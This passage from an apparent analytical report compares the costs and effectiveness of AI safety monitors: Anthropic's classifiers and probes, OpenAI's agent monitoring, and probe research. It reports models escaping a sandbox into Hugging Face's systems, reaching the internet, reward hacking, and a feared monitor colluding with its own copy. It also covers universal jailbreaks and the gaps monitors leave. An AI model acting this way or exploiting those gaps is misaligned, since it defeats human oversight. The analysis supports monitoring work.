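where c₁ is the cost of running the cheap classifier on an exchange, c₂ is the cost of the better one, and f is the fraction of traffic that the cheap one escalates.

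In the 2026 cascade, the cheap classifier checked every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to a better classifier, which cost about three times as much per exchange. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units, and the cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that. Further savings therefore had to come mostly from the cheap classifier, because even a free second classifier would have lowered the total by only 23%.

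The classifier that uses less compute can tolerate more false alarms. A false alarm sends a harmless exchange to the better classifier, which takes some compute but doesn't bother the user. A miss is much worse, because the exchange never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may find the weaker classifier easier to fool, and that tests on fixed sets of prompts would not reveal this.

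The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from other changes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 and improved the software that runs the classifiers, and they credit the updated second classifier alone with a threefold reduction. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for everything else. The arithmetic above gives 2.3 for the cascade, so the published figures don't quite multiply to 5.4, perhaps because "one third" and "10%" are round numbers.

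### Probes

The final design replaces the low-compute classifier with an activation probe. The probe reads activations, the internal numbers the guarded model already computes to write its answer, so it adds very little computation. In a worked example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

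The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Laboratory tests had suggested that the two tend to make different mistakes and catch more together than either does alone.

With c₁ close to zero, the formula reduces to f × c₂, or 0.055 units. The cascade's 0.433 is 7.9 times as high, in line with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report from production. The saving over the original exchange classifier is a little over 40-fold, of which the newer model contributed roughly a factor of three.

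In a laboratory version tested on stored conversations from earlier red teaming, a probe that escalated some conversations to a small classifier used one-hundredth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, and it caught more attacks. At the production escalation rate of 5.5%, the compute saving would be about 18-fold.

The probe system's low cost also depends on suspicious-looking traffic staying rare. If the share of such traffic doubled, for instance because more chemists signed up, the system's cost would roughly double. The older cascade's cost would rise by only 23%, since most of it is fixed. The developer also has to train a new probe for each model, because a probe works on one particular model's internals. Cunningham and colleagues describe that training as extremely efficient, so the main burden is probably testing the new probe.

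### Relative and absolute overhead

Most of the figures in the 2026 paper give the cost of a new classifier system relative to an older one. The 23.7% and the 1% are absolute overheads, meaning the cost of the classifiers divided by the cost of the model they guard. It would be a large error to read the exchange classifier's 50% or the final system's 3.5% as an addition to the cost of running Claude.

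The last column below shows absolute overhead, which is the relative overhead multiplied by the older system's absolute overhead (23.7%, the 2025 figure).

| System | Model it guarded | Cost relative to the earlier pair | Implied absolute overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 36% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 6.6% |
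| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it assumes that all four systems guard a model as expensive as Sonnet 3.5. It also assumes that the 2026 team's version of the earlier pair of classifiers cost as much as the original, although the 2026 version used a smaller model to classify answers.

The 0.8% is close to the "roughly 1%" in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary of the work, but Anthropic's figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, which makes the match less reassuring. At list prices, the 2025 classifiers would add only about 5% to the cost of Opus 4, and 3.5% of that is less than 0.2%. Anthropic may have measured compute directly, used different traffic or rounded up. Its summary doesn't show the calculation, and the 2026 paper gives only relative costs for its own systems.

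Outsiders can't determine the exact figure. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say they can't report the true costs of their methods for commercial reasons, because those costs depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models, so they use illustrative values. Still, every estimate from the published numbers is about 1% or less, so the conclusion that the current system is cheap to run seems safe.

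These percentages exclude delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argue that a small classifier can run alongside the guarded model without delaying the first word of the answer. A cascade adds some delay, but only for the exchanges it escalates.

### Whether protection stayed constant

The 2025 figures are hard to compare on protection because the well-known red-teaming result and the 23.7% overhead came from different systems.

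The red-teamed system was a prototype with larger classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of dangerous questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product.

Sharma and colleagues tested the cheaper system automatically with about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025, later updated) reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude with its ordinary safety training, and 4.4% with the classifiers on. This is an unusually direct comparison with the standard safety package. However, the 86% is not a typical failure rate, because the test set included many of the most effective known attacks.

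Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. The 339 participants who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. A real attacker would not have the automated grader that showed participants when they had succeeded.

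For the 2026 comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities. An attack qualified if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They divided the count by the number of queries that red-teamers had sent:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Production refusals |
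|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Testers took 30 hours to find its one serious vulnerability, and none found a universal jailbreak.

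These counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the original pair, testers would have found 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. If it were exactly as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, they would have found one or none nearly half the time. So there is fair evidence that protection improved on the original design, but hardly any that the final system is stronger than the two before it. The cost comparison only requires that protection didn't obviously get worse while compute fell more than 40-fold, and the counts support that.

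The testing conditions also changed. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme. Those changes should have made the testers more effective, which counts in favour of the newer systems. But each system guarded either a different model or an earlier model tested with different questions, and a newer Claude may resist more attacks by itself. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the 2025 results, think the classifiers matter much more than the model they guard.

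Some attackers are also more capable than bounty hunters. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no equivalent result for the probe system.

The 1% figure excludes the cost of all this testing. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty programme and another $55,000 to the four winners of the public demo. The first programme's payments work out to about $20 an hour over an estimated 4,720 hours. That rate is low because most participants won nothing, and it excludes pay for the staff who ran the programme, wrote the rules, trained the classifiers and read the reports.

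### Refusals

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. That comparison is much weaker than the one on compute.

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38 percentage point increase in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It amounts to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. That figure is per conversation, while the 0.05% is per query, and a conversation can contain many queries. The 2025 classifiers also covered only chemical weapons. With rules for a wider set of CBRN topics, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

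A table in the 2026 paper gives a better comparison. The earlier pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system refused 0.050%, about a third less. The final system's rate is still higher than those of the exchange classifier and the cascade. The probe may be responsible, since Cunningham and colleagues found in the laboratory that it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

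The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, in which the classifiers ran on real queries but didn't block any. This is a good way to count how many ordinary queries a system would block, but it doesn't measure how users would respond to being blocked, for example by rephrasing and triggering the classifier again. The rate also includes any queries the system was right to flag, so the false refusal rate could be slightly lower.

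One query in 2,000 is a small burden on average, but it falls more heavily on people who ask about chemistry. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the 2025 classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

Refusals have risen again because models have become more capable. Anthropic made the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, much stricter because its tests suggested that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Users whose queries were blocked usually got an answer from an older, less capable model instead of a refusal.

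Anthropic rewrote the rules in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If nearly all biology queries fell back before the change, about 15% still did afterwards. That is a far larger burden on biology users than 0.05% of all traffic suggests, even though it affects only one subject.

Fallbacks also make the loss harder to measure, because a count of refusals does not include users who lost some capability by getting a weaker model's answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity and AI engineering as well as biology and chemistry, so the affected prompts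 spanned a much wider range of topics than the weapons questions behind the 1% and 0.05% figures.

### Traffic that the classifiers missed

Cost figures from a deployed system cover only the traffic on which the system runs. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure of this. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that would have stopped a malicious applicant. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

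Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to review what the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming.

Saving compute doesn't seem to have been the motive. For 133 million exchanges of average Claude.ai length, the 2025 classifiers would have cost about $2.1 million at list prices, and a system at 3.5% of that cost about $75,000. The expensive part would have been the engineering work of checking that the classifiers were on everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues had similarly found in red teaming that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attackers through even though the classifiers worked.

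## Reports from developers that monitor their own AI agents

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its internal AI agents takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of that used for the monitored inference. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent monitor has to detect when the model itself does something nobody authorised. OpenAI's estimate is about 20 times the overhead of Anthropic's current misuse classifiers, which flag dangerous requests from users.

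### How OpenAI's system works

OpenAI was monitoring agents before it published that estimate. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described the system the company had in March. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, read each coding agent's session and sent suspicious cases to people. Because this review took place after the session had ended, it couldn't interrupt misconduct.

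Two events in the summer made this look inadequate. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that the unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to The Next Web, a model at this level can find and exploit serious flaws in hardened systems on its own.

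OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response and gives the 20% estimate. In the new system, activation probes check every token the model produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. They examine the agent's tool use, any visible reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

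OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The two periods appear to run consecutively, so an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first detects a concern.

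The rules cover some kinds of work and not others:

| Internal work | Does the August rule require monitoring? |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools, models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above | Yes |
| Evaluations with tools, models at that level or above | Yes |
| Any other inference with tools, Astra | Yes, added after the 7 August finding |
| Any other inference with tools, other models | No, though OpenAI already monitored its coding agents |
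| Work without tools | No |

The Next Web's account has the system covering all inference with Astra, but OpenAI's own text limits this to inference with tools.

OpenAI promised more detail, and in October it described the system's four automated layers. It now tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and runs red-team exercises against the system. The 20% figure describes the system in August, weeks after the breach that prompted much of the work. Later changes could have raised or lowered the figure.

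### What the 20% is a percentage of

The base is the inference that the system monitors. In reinforcement learning, that includes generating attempts at a task but not updating the model afterwards. If generation takes a share s of a run's compute, monitoring adds

overhead on the whole run = 0.20 × s

A run that spends 70% of its compute on generation would therefore need 14% more compute in total, and one that spends half would need 10% more. An evaluation is nearly all inference, so it would need almost 20% more.

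OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The cascade formula from Anthropic's classifiers helps to explain why. With overhead as a share of the monitored inference, it becomes

overhead = a + f × k

where a is the cost of the probes, f is the share of monitored inference that they escalate, and k is the compute the investigators use for each unit of inference they investigate. Probes cost very little, so nearly all of the 20% must come from f × k. OpenAI could arrive at 20% by escalating 1% of the work and spending 20 times its compute on investigating it, or by escalating 20% and spending an equal amount.

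If k is 4, a workload that escalates 1% of its inference has an overhead of 4%, and one that escalates 10% has an overhead of 40%. Cybersecurity evaluations probably have a high escalation rate, because an agent doing its assigned task in them already looks like an attacker.

The same formula gives a k of about 0.18 for Anthropic's system, which escalates 5.5% of traffic for an overhead of about 1%. If OpenAI's system escalated at the same rate, its investigators would be using about 3.6 times as much compute as the work they check. OpenAI's escalation rate isn't public, so the gap in overhead between the two systems could come from more frequent investigations, deeper ones or both.

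OpenAI's 20% figure is weaker evidence than Anthropic's figures. OpenAI calls it a current estimate, and the August post gives neither a method nor a range. The post also gives no detection rate, so readers can't work out how much protection the compute provides. It does state what the 20% is a percentage of, which many reports of this kind omit.

### Costs outside the percentage

The largest costs in OpenAI's announcement may be those it does not quantify. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff ran smaller training jobs to check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

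A pause mostly causes delay. The chips can do other work in the meantime, though some may sit idle, and a competitor may release something first. A two-week pause would lengthen a ten-week run by a fifth, but OpenAI has not published the length of the runs it stopped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also delayed parts of that model's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model.

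Isolation took a great deal of engineering. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Engineers moved untrusted code into stronger sandboxes, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access rights. They also redesigned the network so that one compromised workload could not reach the internet by itself.

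In mid-August, many Astra workloads still had to be moved to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, which suggests that the new security rules had been delaying safety research too. OpenAI says the work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either.

The isolation work used compute as well as labour. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new defences at scale. These agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. This testing uses compute separately from monitoring, and OpenAI plans to run it continuously. By the time of publication, the company was also writing about resuming frontier training.

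How much of this to attribute to worst-case assurance is debatable. The work of building the isolation should count, because any developer that wants to contain a capable agent needs to do it. But OpenAI might have avoided much of the delay from the emergency stop if it had built the same defences before July, so part of that delay came from adding safeguards late. A developer starting now could reasonably expect less disruption, although it would still have to do the engineering.

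Staff costs are also left out. Keeping one person on call at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Doing this for each of the three teams that can be paged takes about 13 people. They can do other work between alerts, which lowers the real cost, but there is still some cost when there are no alerts.

A false alarm that staff can't clear in half an hour also stops useful work. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Olmo 3's developers used, a run on 10,000 GPUs costs $20,000 for each idle hour. Two idle hours a week would be a minor expense. If false alarms became routine, staff would be under pressure to clear them too quickly, and the resulting loss of protection wouldn't appear in any compute figure.

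The percentage given for monitoring overhead can also leave out the extra inference needed after switching to a smaller model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls this extra inference a "monitorability tax". If the switch raised inference compute by 30% and monitoring then added 20%, total compute would be 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times the original, but the monitoring overhead would still be 20%.

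An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the monitoring cost relates to internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers.

### Anthropic's oversight counts

The Next Web reports that at the time of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held. Two weeks later, International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reported that Anthropic was pausing some training and evaluations too.

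Anthropic's published figures on agent oversight are mostly counts. Its statistics for August 2026 cover more than a billion decisions by agents, or about 370 per second. Counts of blocked actions, flagged transcripts and cases sent to people show how much the system handles and how much reaches staff. Calculating the compute overhead would also require the monitor's size and the number of tokens it reads for each decision. That number can vary because some decisions might be short commands and others might make sense only after reading hours of earlier work.

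The human burden is easier to estimate, because it depends on just two numbers besides the total:

review hours = decisions × share sent to a person × hours per case

If one in a million decisions went to a person and each case took half an hour, a billion decisions a month would require 500 hours of review, or about three full-time staff. At one in 100,000, review would require about 30. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a small change in the false alarm rate can greatly change the number of reviewers needed at this scale. Automated review before a case reaches a person saves labour but uses more compute, so a developer with few cases reviewed by people may still have a high compute bill.

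Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million old transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

Having a model read every transcript once, at the $0.80 per million input tokens that Anthropic charged for Haiku 3.5, would have cost about $770,000 if transcripts averaged 2,000 tokens, or about $38 million if they averaged 100,000. Ruling out most transcripts first with a simple text search would have cut either sum sharply. The 481 million figure is therefore very poor evidence of the cost, although it is good evidence of how much material there was.

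### Why monitoring agents costs more

The length of agents' transcripts is only a partial explanation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that about 1,300 transcripts survived from the agents in the Hugging Face breach, and that many ran to millions of tokens. The average exchange in Anthropic's classifier study was about 20,000 tokens. Longer transcripts cost more to monitor, but they also cost more for the agent to produce, so length alone needn't change the cost of monitoring as a percentage of the cost of running the agent.

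It does change the percentage if one suspicious moment sends the whole transcript to an investigator. Suppose a probe wrongly flags one in every 10,000 blocks of 1,000 tokens. The chance that a harmless transcript of n blocks gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

A probe that escalates 0.2% of 20,000-token exchanges would escalate about 9.5% of million-token transcripts, nearly 50 times as large a share of the agent's work. Developers can set a higher threshold for long transcripts, but the probe then misses more of what it is meant to catch.

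Rereading adds to the cost of monitoring. If an agent takes 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that waits until the end reads 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything after each step reads about 5 million. Saving earlier computation avoids most of that repetition, but a separate monitoring model normally has to do its own computation, whereas a probe can reuse the agent's. Checking after each step, so that the agent can be stopped partway through, therefore tends to cost more than reviewing its work after it finishes, which is the approach OpenAI used in March.

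Each investigation also takes more reasoning. Anthropic's misuse system sends difficult cases to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. OpenAI's March system used a leading reasoning model. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the company's account of the system, noted that the model ran at its maximum setting and worried that a model might not report misconduct by a copy of itself. Trusted monitoring reduces that risk but may need extra compute.

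Hall and Thompson report that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on model use while investigating the Hugging Face breach. That is about $300 per transcript, although METR also had to deal with 1.2 million file fragments. At that rate, investigating 481 million transcripts would cost nearly $150 billion. No developer could afford that, so which transcripts get a detailed investigation depends largely on how well the first layer of monitoring selects them.

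Agent monitors also have to cover a broader range of threats. Anthropic wrote its classifier rules around weapons, a subject that most users never raise. An agent monitor has to judge whether an action was authorised, which is often unclear from the action alone. Deleting a folder may be what the user asked for, or it may destroy somebody else's work. The monitor needs the original instructions, the agent's permissions and often the agent's reasoning to tell the difference. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that the probe systems Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by then both address misuse rather than misaligned models. Research on control protocols studies how developers can use models safely without assuming that the models are trustworthy.

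Some of the gap is probably because OpenAI's system is new. Its engineers have had little time to tune thresholds or train smaller investigators, and OpenAI published its estimate while it was still moving workloads to new environments. Anthropic's misuse classifiers also cost far more at first.

Agent monitoring may not become cheaper as quickly, though. Much of Anthropic's saving came from putting a probe in front of an expensive classifier, and OpenAI's system already has probes on every token, so further savings will have to come from escalating less or investigating more efficiently.

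Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) is more favorable to probes. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a hidden answer. Goodfire's probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and the company calls using a second language model as a judge "slow and prohibitively expensive." Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

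Goodfire's own results also suggest a limit on how much a probe can save. Across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks, the company found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, so a probe that correctly escalated every case would send at least half of the work to the expensive investigator. Developers could act directly on the probe's output, which would be far cheaper, but they would have to accept its errors. For a cascade to save much here, a developer would first have to make reward hacking less common by fixing the tasks and scoring rules that encourage it.

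## Laboratory comparisons of monitor compute and latency

In academic experiments, mostly on open models, an activation probe generally adds almost no compute when it reads a model that is already running. A separate classifier adds much more, but the best classifiers catch more harmful requests at the same false alarm rate.

### How a probe computes its score

A language model has a list of activations for every token at each layer, and a linear probe turns those at one layer into a single score. In the version described by Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, the probe averages the activations over all the tokens in a prompt and then takes a weighted sum:

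s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

Here z₁ to z_D are the averaged activations, and D is the number of activations per token. Training on prompts labelled harmful or harmless sets the weights w and the constant b. Another function converts s into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

This sum is the probe's only extra work, because the model has already computed the activations. A separate classifier needs its own pass over the text, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token.

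Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared the two on conversations with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 5,120 activations per token. Their "rolling" probe scores every token, averages the scores within each 16-token window and keeps the highest average, so one harmful passage in a long answer can still raise the alarm. For a text of L tokens and a classifier with P parameters, they estimate

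probe = 2LD + 2L operations

classifier = 2PL operations

Applying the classifier formula to the guarded model as well gives each monitor's overhead:

| System | Operations per exchange | Share of guarded model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 4.5 million | 0.00002% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 3.4 trillion | 12% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 7.0 trillion | 25% |
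| Guarded model, 32 billion parameters | 28 trillion | 100% |

Qwen3Guard uses about 760,000 times as many operations as the probe, but replacing it with the probe would save compute equal to only 12% of the guarded model's, because that is all Qwen3Guard uses. These figures are estimates from formulas, not timings.

### Delay

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) timed the monitors. The main experiments fitted probes to 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model. The comparison also included Latent Guard, an earlier probe, and three large classifiers.

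| Monitor | Chip | Delay | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probe, sharing the model's pass | RTX 3070 Mobile | 4 ms | 80% |
| New probe, with its own pass | RTX 3070 Mobile | 26 ms | 80% |
| Latent Guard, with its own pass | RTX 3090 | 16 ms | 58% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 50 ms | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 74 ms | 93% |
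| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 90 ms | 30% |

The classifiers took 12 to 23 times as long as the shared probe, far less than 760,000 times. A probe's arithmetic should take a tiny fraction of 4 milliseconds, so most of that time is probably spent extracting the activations from the model and starting the calculation. The new probe also ran on a slower laptop chip, so its advantage would probably be larger on equal hardware. But the 26 milliseconds is for a pass through a very small model, and a probe that needed its own pass through a large one would take much longer.

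Of the three classifiers, WildGuard was the fastest and missed almost nothing, while ShieldGemma was the slowest and caught the least. For a chatbot, WildGuard's extra 46 milliseconds seems a short delay to accept for catching nearly all of the 20% that the probe missed. An agent that had to wait for a check at each of 1,000 steps would spend 50 seconds waiting with WildGuard and 4 with the probe.

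Llorente-Saguer also tested old probes on models that had since changed. On Gemma-3, a probe fitted before post-training detected 18% of harmful prompts on the post-trained model, while a newly fitted one detected 75%. In the other three model families, reusing the old probe lost at most 7 points. Fitting the simplest version of a new probe takes less than a millisecond once the activations are available.

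### Spending more on hard cases

Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with terms that respond to combinations of activations:

s = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

Each u is a learned list of weights, each λ is a learned coefficient, k runs from 2 to 5, and r runs from 1 to 64. Training adds the terms for one value of k at a time and leaves the earlier terms fixed, so a developer can stop the calculation after any value of k and still have a working classifier.

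The probe runs further stages only when the score is uncertain. After each stage, it converts s to a probability and stops if the result is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, it stops on a prompt that scores 0.95 after the linear stage but runs the next stage on one that scores 0.6.

The full version has 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe. On the test set of WildGuardMix, which includes many adversarial prompts, it raised the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 points across four models. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On Gemma-3-27B, stopping early gave about the same score as the full version while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than the linear probe.

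That saving is small in absolute terms. With 5,120 activations per token, even the full version has 1.3 million parameters, or 0.004% of a 32-billion-parameter model. Stopping early saves much more when the next stage is a separate language model, as in Anthropic's production system.

### Probes built on speculative decoding

Many recent models come with a small module that guesses the next few tokens, which the main model then checks together. This technique, called speculative decoding, speeds up generation. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) turn the module into a monitor in *Speculative Probing*. They add one to five trained vectors to the end of the text, run the module on them and pass its output to a linear classifier. The module has already processed the text and stored its intermediate results, so only the added vectors need new computation.

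This design can detect a short passage that averaging would hide. Zhang and colleagues inserted personal information into half of a set of documents, each about 2,000 tokens long. A conventional probe that used one averaged vector classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly. The new probe classified all 100 correctly, as did MultiMax, a probe design that scores every token separately and comes from work on Google's Gemini.

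On multilingual safety prompts, the new probes on Qwen3.5-27B were 76–78% accurate, compared with 74.5% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and 67.3% for Llama Guard 3. Unlike the two classifiers, the probes were trained on 10,000 examples from the same dataset, which gave them an advantage.

Zhang and colleagues compare compute using formulas that leave out constant factors. For a text of n tokens and a model with d activations per token, the version of their probe that needs the least compute scales as d² + nd, and MultiMax scales as 100nd. With d at 3,584 and a reasoning trace of 8,192 tokens, the formulas give 42 million for the probe and 2.9 billion for MultiMax, a 70-fold difference. With a 50-token prompt, they give 13 million and 18 million. Most prompts in the safety dataset were shorter than 50 tokens, and at those lengths the constant factors could reverse the ranking,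 since a standard transformer layer has around 12d² parameters. The probe's compute advantage is therefore clearest on long texts.

It also depends on the developer already using speculative decoding. Otherwise, the module has to process the whole text just for the monitor.

### When activations aren't free

A probe loses most of its compute advantage if the monitor can't access the activations of the model that wrote the text. For example, an outside monitor might have access only to the conversation and have to run it through another model to get activations.

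Guan and colleagues used their probe to guard smaller models by replaying exchanges through Qwen2.5-32B. Replaying one exchange takes about 28 trillion operations, roughly eight times as many as running the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. One of the smaller models had 14 billion parameters and had lost much of its safety training after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Blocking the answers the probe flagged cut the jailbreak success rate from 50% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

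That is a large gain in protection for few extra refusals, but by operation count the check cost more than twice as much as running the model it protected. (The difference in chip time would be smaller, because chips read finished text more efficiently than they generate it.)

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replay took about 21 times as much compute as the model itself. Qwen3Guard was the better choice for this model even without considering compute. With both monitors set for a 5% false alarm rate, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe answers and the probe 5.9%. Both let through 2.2% of attempts with one jailbreak, but with another, Qwen3Guard let through 1.6% and the probe 3.5%.

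### Delay measured only under attack

The traffic used in a test can also make a monitor's overhead look small. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads a model's reasoning step by step, looking for logical errors, hijacked goals and endless loops. It runs alongside the model and can stop it partway through. They describe the added delay as negligible, but they measured it only while the model was under attack.

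Stopping an attack early saves time, which can hide the time spent on monitoring. One attack trapped a model in a loop for over 428 seconds, and the monitor ended it in less than 4 seconds. That is a benefit if such attacks are common, but it doesn't measure the delay on an ordinary question, where there is no attack to stop. The most useful figure comes from an attack that changes the answer without making the reasoning much longer. In that case, the monitor increased the response time by about 4%.

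In one failure, the monitor increased the total time from 41.9 to 50.1 seconds. It divides reasoning into steps at blank lines, but a looping model produced none, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step.

Wang and colleagues also used different models for different tests. With Gemini-3-Flash, the monitor found the first faulty step in 87% of flawed reasoning chains and wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones. They used GPT-4o to test whether the monitor could stop attacks, but with that model it found the first faulty step only 69% of the time. No single model produced both the best accuracy and the best attack results.

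### The monitorability tax

Some costs of monitoring fall on the model being monitored. One is the monitorability tax, the extra inference needed after switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer. The reason to pay it is a finding in OpenAI's 2025 study *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Using the rule of two operations per parameter per token, the tax is roughly

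monitorability tax = (P₂ × L₂) / (P₁ × L₁) − 1

where P₁ and L₁ are the original model's parameters and tokens, and P₂ and L₂ are the replacement's.

In a hypothetical case, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model needs 4,000 to do equally well. The tax is 33%. A separate monitor also needs more compute, because it has four times as much to read. If a 4-billion-parameter monitor reads everything once, its compute rises from 8 trillion operations to 32 trillion, and the total for model and monitor rises from 68 trillion to 112 trillion, an increase of 65%.

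The extra compute improves detection, but a developer could instead keep the original model and use the same compute for a stronger monitor. Choosing between the two requires knowing how much each would catch.

### Harder harmless prompts

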